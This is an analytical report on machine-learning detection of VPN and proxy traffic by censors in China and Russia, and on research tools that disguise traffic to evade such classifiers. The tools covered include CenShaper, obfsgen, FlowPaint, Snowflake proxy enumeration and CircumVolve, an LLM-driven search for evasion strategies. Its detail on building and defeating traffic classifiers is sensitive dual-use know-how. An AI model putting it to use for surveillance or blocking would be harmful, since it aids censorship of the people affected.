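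Geneva is a tool that searches automatically for packet manipulations that get past a filter. Lantern reports that MESA researchers separated its traffic from public recordings of ordinary traffic with an AUC of about 1.00, the most impressive score in the files but also the easiest to discount. The AUC is the chance that a classifier gives a randomly chosen target flow a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one. Geneva's flows averaged about 150 bytes, while normal ones ran from 1,000 to 30,000, so a single cut-off on size would have separated most of them. An AUC that rounds to 1.00 can also hide many false positives. A classifier that must flag 0.4% of benign flows to catch every target can still have an AUC of 0.996, but with 1,000 benign flows for every target flow (λ = 1,000), its precision would be 20%.

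For the Pakistani project, a student was to find VPN, proxy and Tor servers with a graph neural network, a model that learns from the pattern of connections between machines. The training data was one day of session logs from TSG's database for Pakistan. According to Lantern, the labels came from spur.us, a commercial service that lists VPN and proxy addresses. A censor could buy the same list and block those addresses directly, so the model would be useful only for servers that the service had missed. The data matters more than the model here, because outside researchers have had to test their detectors on American networks, whereas MESA could use real traffic records from a country that censors.

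### From the laboratory to live traffic

The 2020 trial went badly. The team trained a model to recognise encrypted audio and video and to tell live streams from recorded ones. It labelled the training examples automatically by decrypting the traffic on the user's side with Fiddler, a program that intercepts TLS connections. The model at first failed to load as a SAPP plugin because a software library was missing. Lantern's excerpt from the engineers' log also records stalls during tests in the TSG environment.

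By late 2021, MESA was preparing another video plugin, which relied on bursts of packets and was meant to work under varying network conditions. The team used machine learning in training and planned to put a first version with "burst rules" on a live network, while SAPP logged more measurements for further training. If the plan went ahead, the engineers used a model in the laboratory and sent fixed rules to the filter. Another MESA group reviewed GGFAST, a published method that automatically builds classifiers from short patterns of packet lengths. The plugin that matches length sequences could have used such patterns, though no entry shows that it did.

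The voice-call model in Xinjiang got furthest. At a test site carrying 25 to 70 gigabits per second, TSG was losing packets. Engineers traced the fault to a plugin called "tsg_vulpes", which recognised encrypted voice calls using a model run through ONNX Runtime, a common program for running trained models. The plugin was using a lock, a mechanism that makes processes take turns, and several processes were competing for it. The packet loss stopped when the engineers switched off voice recognition, which the ticket quoted by Lantern calls a temporary solution.

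The test site handled between 7% and 19% of the average load of one of Xinjiang's carriers. A weekly report from May 2023 gives that carrier's traffic as 27.34 petabytes, an average of about 360 gigabits per second. The ticket is good evidence that a learned model ran on live traffic at a useful scale. It is weaker evidence that such models are too slow, because the fault was in how the processes shared the lock, and better programming might have fixed it.

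The engineers turned the model off with a standard command in TSG's settings, which suggests that voice recognition was a product option and not a one-off experiment. Ablove and colleagues mention protocol parsers and blocking rules in the summary of their code analysis, but no learned model. Both accounts can be true because an optional plugin need not be part of every installation.

Recognising calls also differs from finding proxies because voice calls are far more common than circumvention, so a false positive rate that would make a proxy detector unusable could be tolerable. The model could still affect tools that hide in call traffic, such as Snowflake, if their packets did not resemble speech traffic.

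### The claims of "ML-based" detection

According to Lantern's summary, InterSecLab's report lists "ML-based traffic classifiers" among TSG's components. WIRED reported more specifically that machine learning is used to identify flows that probably belong to a VPN or circumvention tool from the metadata of encrypted traffic. Lantern's account of the WIRED report comes from a Chinese blog's weekly news digest, so it is several steps removed from any leaked document.

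The leaked files support the general claim better than the specific one. The closest document, a MESA overview of the engine inside TSG, describes recognising VPNs first by protocol signatures and then, for traffic that no signature matches, by statistical and behavioural features. Lantern tags this entry as a machine-learning classifier, but engineers can set statistical thresholds by hand, as they could have done for the five-second query. Another document describes a database that groups unidentified traffic by a "fingerprint" field so that staff can name new protocols. Lantern gives that entry only medium confidence, and the grouping could be simple sorting.

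TSG had at least one learned model, for voice calls, and MESA had learned VPN classifiers in a research repository. Lantern's index contains no record of a learned VPN classifier blocking a customer's traffic, but it covers only selected findings from a very large collection, so such a record could exist elsewhere in the files.

### Since the files end

A research project could have become a product in the two years since. That interval is realistic, because MESA went from a failing test plugin in 2020 to a planned live version of a different plugin in late 2021. The VPN recordings date from March 2023, about 20 months before the signature log ends. The log shows that Geedge was still adding signatures built from fingerprints, lengths, bytes and addresses in the last eight of those months, which is consistent with the company having no learned replacement ready or not needing one.

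Geedge could add a model later without a new firewall, either as a plugin, like voice recognition, or by sending out rules derived from the model in an ordinary signature update.

The leak also covers only one of several suppliers. Wu explains that the Great Firewall is a collection of systems, and that different organisations support it under individual contracts and tenders. The team that wrote the 2021 rule, or whatever China has used against TLS-based proxies since 2022, may have worked for another organisation.

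## Government plans, budgets and stated success rates

Russia's plans are easier to follow than China's because Russian journalists regularly obtain budget and programme documents. Officials write these to request money and account for it, so they are good evidence of what the state pays for but weak evidence of how well it works. Comparable documents from other states are scarce. For instance, Geedge's foreign customers are known mainly from its leaked files. Eurasia Daily Monitor's *Russia Ramps Up Internet Censorship* (November 2024) predicts that other authoritarian states will import Russia's model, but does not identify any purchases.

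### The machine-learning filter

In January 2026 Forbes Russia reported that Roskomnadzor had set aside 2.27 billion rubles, about 25 million dollars, for a traffic filter based on machine learning. According to CyberInsider, the project was part of a federal requirement that agencies report on their adoption of AI, which gives agencies a reason to apply the term broadly.

On 13 November Forbes reported, from the agency's programme document for 2026–2028, that the system was finished. Meduza's *Russia rolls out AI-powered Internet traffic filtering system* (2026) reports that the filter runs a Russian-made model on in-house infrastructure and supplements the TSPU devices within ASBI, the national system for securing the Russian part of the internet. In January Forbes had expected the model to be Astra AI, from the Russian company Astra Group. Roskomnadzor has not disclosed the developer,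 the type of model, its training data, how much traffic it processes, whether it can block anything by itself, or its error rate.

The experts Forbes consulted described different systems. In The Moscow Times' *Роскомнадзор потратил 2 миллиарда рублей на ИИ для блокировок VPN* (2026), Dmitry Kuteinikov of RKS Global expects the model to estimate from outward signs how likely a connection is to be circumventing a block. That would be a classifier like those tested at Merit. Leonid Konik of Comnews Research said that Roskomnadzor currently uses a neural network to analyse signatures, which he called a basic minimum. His description would also fit a model that helps engineers sort signatures while the filtering devices still apply ordinary rules. An earlier Roskomnadzor project, described by The Bell, used AI to search published pages, rather than encrypted traffic, for banned content to add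 to the blocking register. It aimed to cut the time this took from three hours in 2023 to one hour by the end of 2026.

Sources also disagree about when Roskomnadzor began using AI against VPNs. Rodeheffer writes in *Russia Continues Creation of Sovereign National Internet* that the agency's technical arm, the General Radio Frequency Center, had confirmed doing so by spring 2026. But Kommersant's *Пропускная дееспособность* (2026) cites a source familiar with the government's discussions, who said in October that the "intelligent" algorithms then analysing traffic were not AI. If that source is right, the new filter had been in use for a few weeks at most when Forbes reported it.

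The price is plausible for a national classifier. At the prices assumed earlier, the invented country of 100 million users needed 3.9 million dollars for cards and 1.8 million a year for engineers. Capturing the traffic would cost more. Russian industry sources put Russia's average traffic at 30 terabits per second in 2024, about three times the invented country's. If the peak is twice the average, a separate capture system would need about 3,000 machines and 30 million dollars, more than the whole budget. But the TSPU devices already receive the traffic, so a classifier that took packet sizes from them could fit within the 25 million budget, as could a small pilot project.

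### What the budgets pay for

According to Bloomberg (2024), Forbes reported in September 2024 a plan to spend 59 billion rubles over five years on upgrading the filters, or about 12 billion a year. The draft budget of October 2026 allots nearly 60 billion to ASBI over three years, or about 20 billion a year. Two years earlier, the plan for those same three years was 32 billion.

The government has not explained the increase. Experts quoted in Meduza's *Russia to double spending on internet traffic blocking and filtering* (2026) point to growing traffic, more expensive processors and memory, and sanctions that make imported parts harder to get. Alexey Amelkin, who heads an association of telecom operators, added that TSPU devices would also need funding if they began to use AI. Most of the known funding goes to ordinary equipment. In 2026 Roskomnadzor planned to spend almost 10.2 billion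 rubles on installing and upgrading TSPU devices, more than four times the price of the machine-learning filter.

Some of the investment does not appear in these budgets. A subsidiary of Rostelecom, the state-controlled telecom operator, received about 10 billion rubles in new capital by February 2026, according to www1.ru (2026). The subsidiary owns RDP.RU, which develops deep traffic filtering.

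### Four success rates

Since 2023, officials and official documents have given four figures for how much VPN use the state blocks or intends to block:

| Date | Origin | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Claim by the General Radio Frequency Center | 90% of civilian VPNs already blocked |
| September 2024 | State budget | 96% by 2030, with machine learning |
| Reported in spring 2026 | Subsidy document for ASBI | 92% "effectiveness" by 2030 |
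| October 2026 | Draft national plan for AI up to 2030 | 95% effectiveness, with AI |

The first two figures come from Eurasia Daily Monitor, and the third from TechRadar's *Russia's censor body, Roskomnadzor, wants to block 92% of VPN apps*. Kommersant saw the fourth in a draft of the plan. The Digital Development Ministry told the newspaper that the current version contains no such information, and a source said that agencies had proposed measures that might never be carried out.

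The targets for 2030 went from 96% to 92% and then to 95%, so the figures do not form a consistent series. They are also hard to reconcile with how many people use VPNs. If the state was blocking 90% of VPNs in 2023, this did little to stop their spread. In an April 2026 survey, more than half of Russians aged 18 to 45 admitted to using one, according to Kolomychenko (2026), in *Kremlin Struggles to Solve a VPN Problem of Its Own Making*. Russians had downloaded VPNs more than nine million times in March. Kolomychenko, the journalist who found the 92% target, considers such vague goals standard bureaucratic practice, because they let agencies claim that they spent the money as intended whatever the result.

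### What "95% of VPNs" could mean

The government has not defined "effectiveness", so the 95% could be a share of services, protocols, users or flows. A classifier would have to meet a different requirement in each case.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Russians use 100 VPN services and the five largest have 60% of the users. Roskomnadzor could block the other 95 services, or 95% of the total, and most users would still be connected. Counting blocked protocols has the same weakness. OpenVPN and WireGuard are easy to recognise, but everyone who abandons them can switch to a single protocol that is harder to recognise, such as VLESS.

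A target for flows may achieve little, although it sounds stricter. If a filter has a 95% chance of blocking each connection attempt, a program that tries 20 times has a 64% chance of getting through at least once, and many VPNs can carry a whole session over one connection. The share of users who cannot connect at all would be the closest measure of what the state wants. In March 2026 the digital development minister, Maksut Shadayev, described the task as reducing VPN use, according to The Moscow Times (2026). But the state cannot easily count users whose VPN traffic it fails to recognise.

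The draft AI plan also proposed that AI should analyse the features of 70% of blocked VPN services, or about 330 of the 469 that Roskomnadzor had blocked by spring 2026. Engineers could meet this target in a laboratory by running a model on recorded traffic from each service, even if no filtering device ever used the results.

### The missing false positive rate

None of the four figures comes with a false positive rate, and without one they cannot be judged, because a filter that cut every foreign connection would block all VPN servers abroad. The table shows what a filter that catches 95% of circumventing flows would do at three false positive rates, if each user opens 1,000 benign flows a day and λ is 1,000:

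| FPR | Precision | Wrong blocks per user |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5% | 1.7% | 55 a day |
| 0.29% | 25% | 3 a day |
| 0.0055% | 95% | 1 every 18 days |

The only public error figure for Russia's current filtering comes from an anonymous source in the network industry, who told Kommersant that errors run at 5–6%. The article does not specify what the percentage is a share of. If 5–6% of legitimate connections fail, the first row applies, and ordinary browsing would be close to unusable. If 5–6% of blocks are mistaken, the last row applies, with an FPR a thousand times lower. The second reading is more believable, but the figure is still one person's estimate.

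The same source warned that at high traffic volumes even a small error rate would block a lot of legitimate traffic, and suggested using the model only as a first filter. The model would flag a suspicious server, a separate system would connect to it as an ordinary VPN client, and Roskomnadzor would block the address only if the server answered as a VPN. The OpenVPN system tested at Merit reached its low error rate in much the same way. A second source, in the IT industry, expected AI to catch more VPNs but also to produce many false alarms early in training.

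### Where the target is no longer rare

Mass VPN use raises a classifier's precision by making circumvention less rare. Suppose, using invented shares, that three in ten Russian internet users have a circumvention tool and send a third of their flows through it. One flow in ten would then be circumventing, and λ would be 9 instead of 1,000. The neural network that Wails and colleagues trained against obfs4 would have a precision of 97%, and even the old decision tree, which wrongly flagged 6% of benign flows, would reach 64%. Tools that bundle connections would raise λ, but the usual objection that circumvention is too rare to find is weaker in Russia than in China.

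However, the number of wrong blocks hardly changes. With 900 benign flows per user a day, the network would still wrongly block between two and three of them, and the decision tree would block 54.

Many VPN connections are also legitimate. Russian state bodies and companies signed VPN contracts worth 24.5 billion rubles in 2025, according to figures from the research company SKB Kontur reported by www1.ru. State institutions accounted for 19.87 billion of this, about as much as the state now plans to spend each year on ASBI. Kuteinikov expects corporate VPNs and cloud services to be blocked by mistake, and Kommersant's network source said voice traffic was also a difficulty.

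The state has responded by keeping lists of exceptions, which also need policing. In August 2026 the authorities wanted to remove an address from the permitted list if they found circumvention infrastructure there, according to BFM.ru's *В России ужесточат проверку разрешенных VPN-сервисов* (2026). Hosting companies might have to suspend some customers within 30 minutes.

### Overloaded filters

A classifier cannot block traffic that the filters do not inspect. The ministry plans to raise the total capacity of the TSPU 2.5-fold by 2030, to 954 terabits per second, at a cost of about 15 billion rubles. This implies a present capacity of about 380 terabits per second, more than twelve times Russia's average traffic in 2024, yet some devices cannot handle the traffic they receive.

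One reason is that sites differ widely, which the total does not show. When a device is overloaded, the system switches to a bypass mode that lets traffic through unfiltered, according to the Free Russia Forum's (2026) summary of Kommersant's reporting. Filtering broke down temporarily on the night of 22 March 2026. A flow that crosses several operators' networks may also pass through several devices and use capacity in each. The expansion should help, and one cybersecurity executive told Kommersant that the planned capacity would be enough to analyse all Russian traffic and leave room for more complex rules.

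Gaps in coverage limit how much a filter can block. If 3% of circumventing flows cross devices in bypass mode, the filter must catch 97.9% of the rest to block 95% overall. Running a model inside the TSPU could widen those gaps if it slowed the devices down. Alexey Lukatsky of the Russian security company Positive Technologies expects AI to become a bottleneck that irritates users. The phrase "in-house infrastructure" may mean that the model would run on separate machines, which would reduce that risk.

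The state also fines operators to close gaps in filtering. Courts penalised 28 violations between October 2025 and March 2026. In the cases that Mediazona examined, Roskomnadzor's monitoring centre had opened a blocked site, usually YouTube, over a provider's network and found no record of the connection on the TSPU. A bill would raise the fine to four million rubles, which would hurt small providers most.

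### How much overblocking Russia accepts

Roskomnadzor's blocks have repeatedly cut off legitimate sites. Its rule against encrypted site names made thousands of Cloudflare-hosted websites inaccessible, according to ACF, and its size limit on data from foreign hosts stops most pages there from loading. Mobile internet shutdowns go much further, and one in central Moscow lasted nearly three weeks in March 2026. Officials attribute the shutdowns to the threat of Ukrainian drones, though regions far from the front are also affected. A law that the State Duma approved in February lets the security service, the FSB, demand shutdowns without citing a security threat.

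Suppose a shutdown stops a million people from opening 500 flows each in a day. That is 500 million failed connections, at least 59 times the daily wrong blocks estimated earlier for the hidden-handshake detector in a country of 100 million users. A state that accepts shutdowns might well accept such a detector. The comparison is imperfect because a shutdown is local and temporary and comes with a public justification, whereas a classifier's mistakes would affect the whole country every day without explanation.

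### Lists of permitted sites

During shutdowns, the state allows only approved services. The list began in September 2025 with 57 websites, including banks, state media, online shops and the state messenger Max, and has grown since. With this list in force, the filter can block a foreign proxy without a classifier, because it blocks every unapproved address. It also blocks almost all legitimate foreign traffic and most Russian sites.

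Some detection is still necessary. ACF describes a tool, vk-turn-proxy, that sends VPN traffic through the relay servers of VK Calls, a Russian video-call service that the filter permits. A censor trying to find it by traffic analysis would have to tell disguised data from real calls, but only on one company's servers. The censor could also order the company to close the loophole. The tool has already lost access to a similar service run by Yandex.

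### Charges, payments and penalties

In spring 2026 the ministry told mobile operators to charge customers for foreign traffic above 15 gigabytes a month. TechRadar gives the price as 150 rubles per extra gigabyte and reports technical delays. Someone who used 30 gigabytes in a month through a VPN server abroad would pay 2,250 rubles, or about 27 dollars. The operator would only need to count the bytes that cross the border, not recognise the VPN. People who use foreign services without a VPN would pay too. A proxy with an entry server inside Russia, similar to the domestic entry servers of China's "airport" proxy services, could avoid the charge because the user's own connection would be domestic.

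In October the ministry was considering a broader version that would route all traffic from foreign domains through the TSPU and cap each user's volume, according to Vesti.ru (2026), citing Forbes. Experts consulted by Forbes saw technical obstacles, including the need to separate foreign traffic from Russian traffic.

Other measures make VPNs harder to obtain without requiring traffic analysis. Russia banned VPN advertising in 2025 and made VPN use an aggravating circumstance for some crimes, though using one remains legal. Mobile operators stopped customers from topping up Apple accounts from their phone balance, a common way to pay for VPNs. Apple keeps removing VPN apps from its Russian store at Roskomnadzor's demand. Kolomychenko reports that officials are considering fines for users, which would require some way to identify them.

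### Detection by websites and apps

Russia has also moved part of the detection to the online services that people connect to. In late March 2026 Shadayev told more than twenty large internet companies, including Yandex, VK and Sberbank, to refuse service to VPN users from 15 April. Companies that did not comply could be removed from the permitted list and lose their official status as IT firms.

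The ministry's manual, which Mediazona describes, sets out three stages:

1. The company compares the user's IP address with databases of Russian and blacklisted addresses.
2. The company's app sends one request to a Russian domain and one to a foreign domain, then compares the responses to see whether a VPN is carrying only some of the traffic.
3. The company extends the checks to desktop computers.

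These checks avoid the hardest part of traffic classification, which is guessing the purpose of an encrypted flow to an unknown server. The operator of a Russian website can see directly that a customer is connecting from a server in Amsterdam. The first check also catches customers who really are abroad. Companies are supposed to exempt corporate VPNs, if necessary by checking whether the use falls in working hours or by comparing the phone's GPS position with its mobile base station.

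Users can evade the checks by excluding Russian apps from the VPN, and iPhones reveal little about VPN use to apps. The companies' logs could still help Roskomnadzor. Many simple proxies contact websites from the same address that accepts their users' connections, so a list of foreign addresses from which thousands of Russian customers log in would contain many proxy servers. The agency could block these servers directly or use them to train a classifier. Rodeheffer notes that it is unclear how much user data the companies will have to share with the agency.

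### Where the costs are felt

The shutdowns and blocks also cause problems for the state. Shops in some regions stopped taking cards, and people of all political views learned to use VPNs. Large Russian platforms worried that turning away VPN users would reduce their traffic. Many foreign code repositories have blocked Russian addresses since 2022, and software developers who had relied on VPNs to reach them lost access.

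In June 2026 Roskomnadzor responded to the developers' complaints at a closed meeting with IT companies. IntelliNews' *Russia plans a state-run VPN* (2026) describes the response as a state-run VPN that would restore access to those repositories. This would reduce the need for a more precise filter, since Roskomnadzor could let its own VPN through and continue to block the others.

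## Tests in which the traffic is changed to avoid detection

The earlier tests measured detection of tools whose developers had not yet responded to the detector. A censor that deployed such a detector would soon face altered traffic. The detector's usefulness would then depend on how much of that traffic it still detected and how easily the censor could restore the earlier detection rate.

### A small change to obfs4

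Wails and colleagues tested their own detectors on a slightly altered version of obfs4, which they called obfs⋆. Their hand-tuned decision tree detected none of the altered traffic, because the tree checked for particular features of obfs4. A neural network that they retrained on obfs⋆ traffic detected it well enough for the server-level rule to find all seven obfs⋆ bridges.

Retraining was easy because every obfs⋆ bridge produced the same kind of traffic and the researchers could generate as much of it as they liked. Newer designs try to make retraining harder for the censor.

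### A different disguise for each proxy

In CenShaper, Hussain and colleagues give each proxy its own traffic pattern by assigning it a "persona", a legitimate TLS server whose traffic it imitates. A set of decision trees first learns from 8,000 recorded connections to many servers how packet sizes, directions and delays depend on one another. The provider then adapts the trees to the chosen server with 160 recorded connections. When a user connects, the client and the proxy feed the same secret from the TLS handshake into the trees, so both get the same schedule for the first 20 data packets. They pad, split or delay packets to fit it.

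In the test, an automated browser visited 2,000 popular sites through five common proxy protocols, using 100 personas. With a false positive rate of 1%, a version of Merit's hidden-handshake detector found 86–90% of the connections without CenShaper and about 3% with it. But nobody had retrained the detector on shaped traffic, so the result resembles the hand-tuned tree's failure against obfs⋆.

The researchers also trained XGBoost on shaped traffic. At the same false positive rate, its success depended on which proxies had supplied the examples:

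| Training examples | Shaped flows found |
|---|---|
| Every persona in use | 77% |
| Other servers of the same service | 42% |
| Other services only | 8.2% |

Retraining therefore works if the censor has traffic from the target persona. A censor that gets that traffic by connecting to the proxy already knows its address and can block it without a classifier. The 77% result matters mainly if several proxies share a persona or if the provider's list of personas leaks. Sharing could be hard to avoid at scale. The 295 servers in the evaluation belonged to only 177 services, so a provider with more than 177 proxies would need more recordings.

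Another weakness is that a proxy may imitate the traffic pattern of a well-known service from an address the service does not use, and a censor could notice the mismatch. Hussain and colleagues argue that the censor would have to learn the patterns of many services and keep them up to date, while a provider can easily change a persona. Learning the patterns may be easier at a national gateway than they suggest, because 99.8% of the TLS 1.3 flows in their data carried a readable site name, which a censor could use to label training examples automatically.

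CenShaper also shapes only the first 20 data packets, whereas the best network of Wails and colleagues used up to 5,000 packets. CenShaper can shape more, but shaping a whole connection could slow it badly unless the persona suits what the user is doing.

The program needs few computing resources. It generates a schedule in about 0.25 milliseconds and uses 62 megabytes of memory once loaded. However, its TLS handshake is slower. The client sent its first message 10.8 milliseconds after the connection opened, compared with 1.3 milliseconds for ordinary proxy software. A censor could measure that difference until the developers remove it.

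### Sending on a schedule

Padding and delays can only make packets larger and later. Proxy traffic already has larger bursts and longer delays than ordinary TLS, so these methods cannot remove the differences. In *obfsgen*, Wu, Du and colleagues (2026) classified 30 deployed circumvention tools that alter packet sizes or timing and found that 27 act only when the user's program sends data.

The researchers' own system, obfsgen, sends packets on a schedule that is independent of the user's data. The data waits in a buffer until the next scheduled packet, and padding fills any remaining space. A neural network with about seven million parameters generates the schedule by predicting the size and timing of each TLS record from all the earlier ones. The researchers trained the network on 23.4 million connections recorded at a campus gateway.

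They tested obfsgen on a local network with six classifiers: a comparison of histograms, a random forest, Markov chains (which model each record from the one before it) and three kinds of neural network. The examples of existing tools covered nine tunnelling protocols, namely Trojan, VLESS and VMess, each in three configurations. The table gives the result for the best classifier under three assumptions about the censor, with the share found at a false positive rate of 0.6%:

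| What the censor trains on | AUC, existing tools | AUC, obfsgen | Existing tools found | obfsgen found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal traffic and the nine tunnels | 1.000 | 0.56–0.58 | 100% | 1.6–1.8% |
| Normal traffic only | 0.965 | 0.61–0.64 | 18.4% | 1.7–3.0% |
| Normal traffic and output of the proxy's own model | not tested | 0.76–0.84 | not tested | 5.2–7.8% |

An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. A censor would probably not match the perfect score against existing tools, since Merit's detector found 74–85% of comparable flows on live traffic. As with CenShaper, the largest drop occurs in classifiers that had no examples of the new tool. A censor with a copy of the model does noticeably better, but still misses more than nine flows in ten at that error rate.

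Wu, Du and colleagues warn that another classifier might still detect a system that resists the ones they tested. They tested several types, hoping that the best would come close to the best a censor could build. The same warning applies to the other systems here. When the researchers replayed genuine campus connections through obfsgen's machinery, without its model, a censor that knew the system could still partly detect them (AUC 0.65–0.71). Some of the detectable signal therefore comes from the rules that keep the two ends synchronized. Anyone can read these rules in the public code, and a better classifier might make use of them.

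Keeping the model secret helps, but each provider must then record enough normal traffic to train its own, because a shared public model is also available to every censor.

Disguising traffic with obfsgen makes it much slower. With a round trip of 100 milliseconds, one connection delivered about 3 kilobytes a second from the server, a third of what the application was trying to send. At that rate, a two-megabyte web page would take about 11 minutes. Between half and two-thirds of the bytes sent were padding. A user can open many connections at once to go faster, but this gives the censor more flows to judge, and obfsgen does not disguise patterns across connections. Processing power is less of a problem, since one processor core can shape roughly 23 to 72 megabits per second.

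### Generated protocols and edited headers

UPGen, a later project by Wails and other researchers, automatically generates new encrypted protocols. Unlike obfs4, these have some visible structure, so they might pass for legitimate protocols that the censor does not recognise. Ling, Gan and Qian compared UPGen with obfs4 and their own system, FlowPaint, in *One-Prompt Censorship Evasion via Generative Diffusion Models* (2026). FlowPaint turns a flow's packet headers into an image, edits the image with a diffusion model (the type of AI that generates pictures) following a written instruction, and converts it back into packets.

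They trained four classifiers on 800 disguised flows and 2,400 benign ones, leaving one of four benign protocols out of the training data each time. The table shows the range of detection rates over the four rounds, with the false positive rate held to at most 0.1%:

| Classifier | obfs4 | UPGen | FlowPaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 100% | 100% | 94–99% |
| Deep Fingerprinting (neural network) | 94–100% | 87–100% | 80–92% |
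| nPrintML (automatically chosen models) | 100% | 100% | 0–99% |
| Decision tree | 0–100% | 0–99% | 0% |

FlowPaint avoided detection best, but a censor could choose the random forest, which still caught at least 94% of FlowPaint's flows. Ling and colleagues object that this classifier wrongly flagged 25% of benign flows at its default threshold. Exactly 25% of the benign test flows came from the protocol missing from the training data, so the random forest probably mislabelled that protocol's flows and few others. A censor could fix this by adding examples of the protocol to the training data.

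The test is also too small to show much about how the classifier would perform on a national network. It used 800 benign flows, so even one false alarm would have exceeded the 0.1% limit. UPGen's poor result comes from a comparison by the developers of a rival system and needs to be replicated independently.

UPGen needs much less computing power than FlowPaint. In simulation it forwarded data about as fast as an unprotected connection, at nearly 11 gigabits per second, although some versions needed extra round trips to start. FlowPaint reached 3 gigabits per second and took about 1.9 seconds to deliver the first byte. The image-editing part of its model has about 2.6 billion parameters, several hundred times as many as obfsgen's whole model, and would be a heavy load for a phone.

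### Many short-lived proxies

Shaping protects individual flows. A circumvention tool can also replace its proxies so quickly that a censor never collects enough flows to classify any of them. Snowflake does this by using volunteers' browsers as proxies. An earlier measurement found that its proxies turned over at 2.7% an hour, so half would be gone after about 25 hours. Most of these proxies serve one user at a time over a long connection, so few would reach the 32 flows that the server-level rule needs.

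A censor can look for the proxies without traffic analysis by posing as a user. Chen, Bocovich and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Practical Enumeration and Blocking Attacks on the Snowflake Circumvention System*, ran two modified clients that repeatedly asked Snowflake's broker for a proxy. Over 48 days in May and June 2025, they collected more than 21,000 addresses. Snowflake had roughly 150,000 proxies on an average day, so the clients missed most of them. The number of new addresses per thousand broker answers also fell, from 67 in the first week to 18 in the last.

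The list went out of date more slowly than the turnover of proxies suggests. A list frozen on one day covered 79% of the proxies the clients saw the next day and about 65% of those they saw two weeks later. The broker favoured stable, high-capacity proxies, so the clients kept receiving the same ones. During a surge in Iranian demand in June, the small home proxies were busy and the clients saw mostly large proxies on rented servers. These large proxies were the most useful to block.

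Blocking every address on the growing list would have forced a user to retry about 25 times on average by the end, which takes a little over a minute at three seconds per attempt. Blocking every network in which a proxy had appeared would have raised the average above 1,300 retries, or more than an hour.

A more selective censor could have blocked only the 1% of networks that appeared most often. This would have cut off about 30% of the observed proxies, while affecting none of the 100 most popular websites and about 2.5% of the top million. Most of the networks in that 1% belong to home internet providers, which host few websites. But Chen and colleagues counted only websites. Blocking foreign households would also break some direct connections between users, such as those used for calls and games.

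No one was actually blocked, so these figures are estimates. Stronger attacks were only simulated. In the simulation, 32 clients asking for proxies once a second found about 95% of all proxies in 30 days. Blocking those proxies made 86% of connection attempts fail at first, though the median affected user succeeded after three retries. When proxies were replaced four times as fast, the failure rate fell to 31%. The simulation left out network delays and losses, so the comparison between settings is more reliable than the absolute numbers.

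Snowflake's developers have since changed the broker to tell each proxy when it may next request work, and in August 2026 they added code that rejects early requests. This stops large proxies from crowding out small ones. Limiting the censor's requests is harder, because honest users often have to retry and may share an address.

### A language model that searches for evasions

A model can also help makers of circumvention tools look for gaps in a filter. *Geneva* (2019) automated this search with a genetic algorithm that tried different combinations of dropping, duplicating and splitting packets and altering their headers. CircumVolve has a large language model write small Python programs, test them, and improve the best ones using scores and error messages. UMass Amherst's *Researchers Use AI to Outsmart Nation-State Internet Censorship* (2026) credits CircumVolve to Ali Zohaib and Jade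 Sheffey, doctoral students supervised by Amir Houmansadr.

*CircumVolve, a study using large language models to search for censorship evasion* (2026), an article by the anoni.net community, describes tests of programs against a simulated censor and on networks in China, Iran, Pakistan and Kazakhstan. The researchers found 47 strategies that worked, 27 of them apparently new, across five standard protocols including DNS, TLS and QUIC. Each protocol had at least one working strategy in every country where they tried it, though a strategy that worked in one country might fail in another. The median model cost of a successful run was under one dollar.

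These strategies exploit gaps in filters that apply rules to standard protocols, such as reading the site name in the first packet. The researchers did not test fully encrypted protocols, and changing one opening packet would do little against a classifier that examines the sizes of the next 25. CircumVolve is therefore weak evidence about learned classifiers on live traffic. It is more relevant to a censor that trains a model in the laboratory and deploys fixed rules derived from it, because those rules can have the same kinds of gaps.

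### Which side adapts more cheaply

A change in traffic must reduce detection a great deal before it protects a busy proxy at a fixed address. The server-level formula shows how much. The table keeps the earlier risk of one wrong label per million servers:

| Case | Flows found | FPR | Flows needed to judge a server |
|---|---|---|---|
| obfs4, neural network | 96% | 0.051% | 32 |
| CenShaper, censor has examples of every persona | 77% | 1% | 51 |
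| CenShaper, censor has examples of the same service | 42% | 1% | 173 |
| CenShaper, censor has examples of other services only | 8.2% | 1% | about 5,600 |
| obfsgen, censor has the model | 7.8% | 0.6% | about 5,600 |
| obfsgen, censor has examples of older tools only | 1.8% | 0.6% | about 200,000 |

When detection falls from 96% to 42%, the censor needs to observe only a few more minutes of one user's browsing. The large numbers are upper limits because the formula is loose when both rates are small, and a tighter bound reduces 5,600 to roughly 600–750. They also depend on the assumption that every proxy is equally easy to detect. CenShaper's 8.2% could instead mean that a few personas are easy to detect and the rest are almost undetectable, in which case the censor would find a few proxies quickly and never find the others.

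Retraining a classifier takes little computing, and a censor can run public tools to collect examples, as the obfs⋆ test showed. CenShaper makes collecting them harder because the censor needs examples for each persona instead of each tool. Private obfsgen models would have a similar effect. Engineers must also check each new model's errors.

Tool makers can write a change quickly. In January 2022, researchers told developers how to get around China's rule against random-looking traffic with small changes to the client and none to the server, and by the next day three developers had added the workaround. The rule was still the same more than a year later. Getting a change to users takes longer, because people in a censored country have to download an update. *Just add WATER* (2023) describes a system that lets an app load a new way of disguising traffic without replacing the whole program,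 and CenShaper runs as a module in that system. Providers that already send out new server addresses could send the modules in the same way.

Cheap search tools are available to censors too. CircumVolve's developers have released its code and successful strategies, and acknowledge that censors could use them to close gaps before circumvention tools adopt the strategies. They published partly because earlier research suggests that censors take months to put new techniques into production. A censor with staff who can define the tests could also run the system against its own equipment for a few dollars.

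CenShaper's personas and obfsgen's private models must reach every paying user of a commercial service, including any censor that buys a subscription. However good the disguise, the censor would then have the proxy addresses and the examples needed to train a classifier to detect the provider's other proxies, if those share a model or persona.
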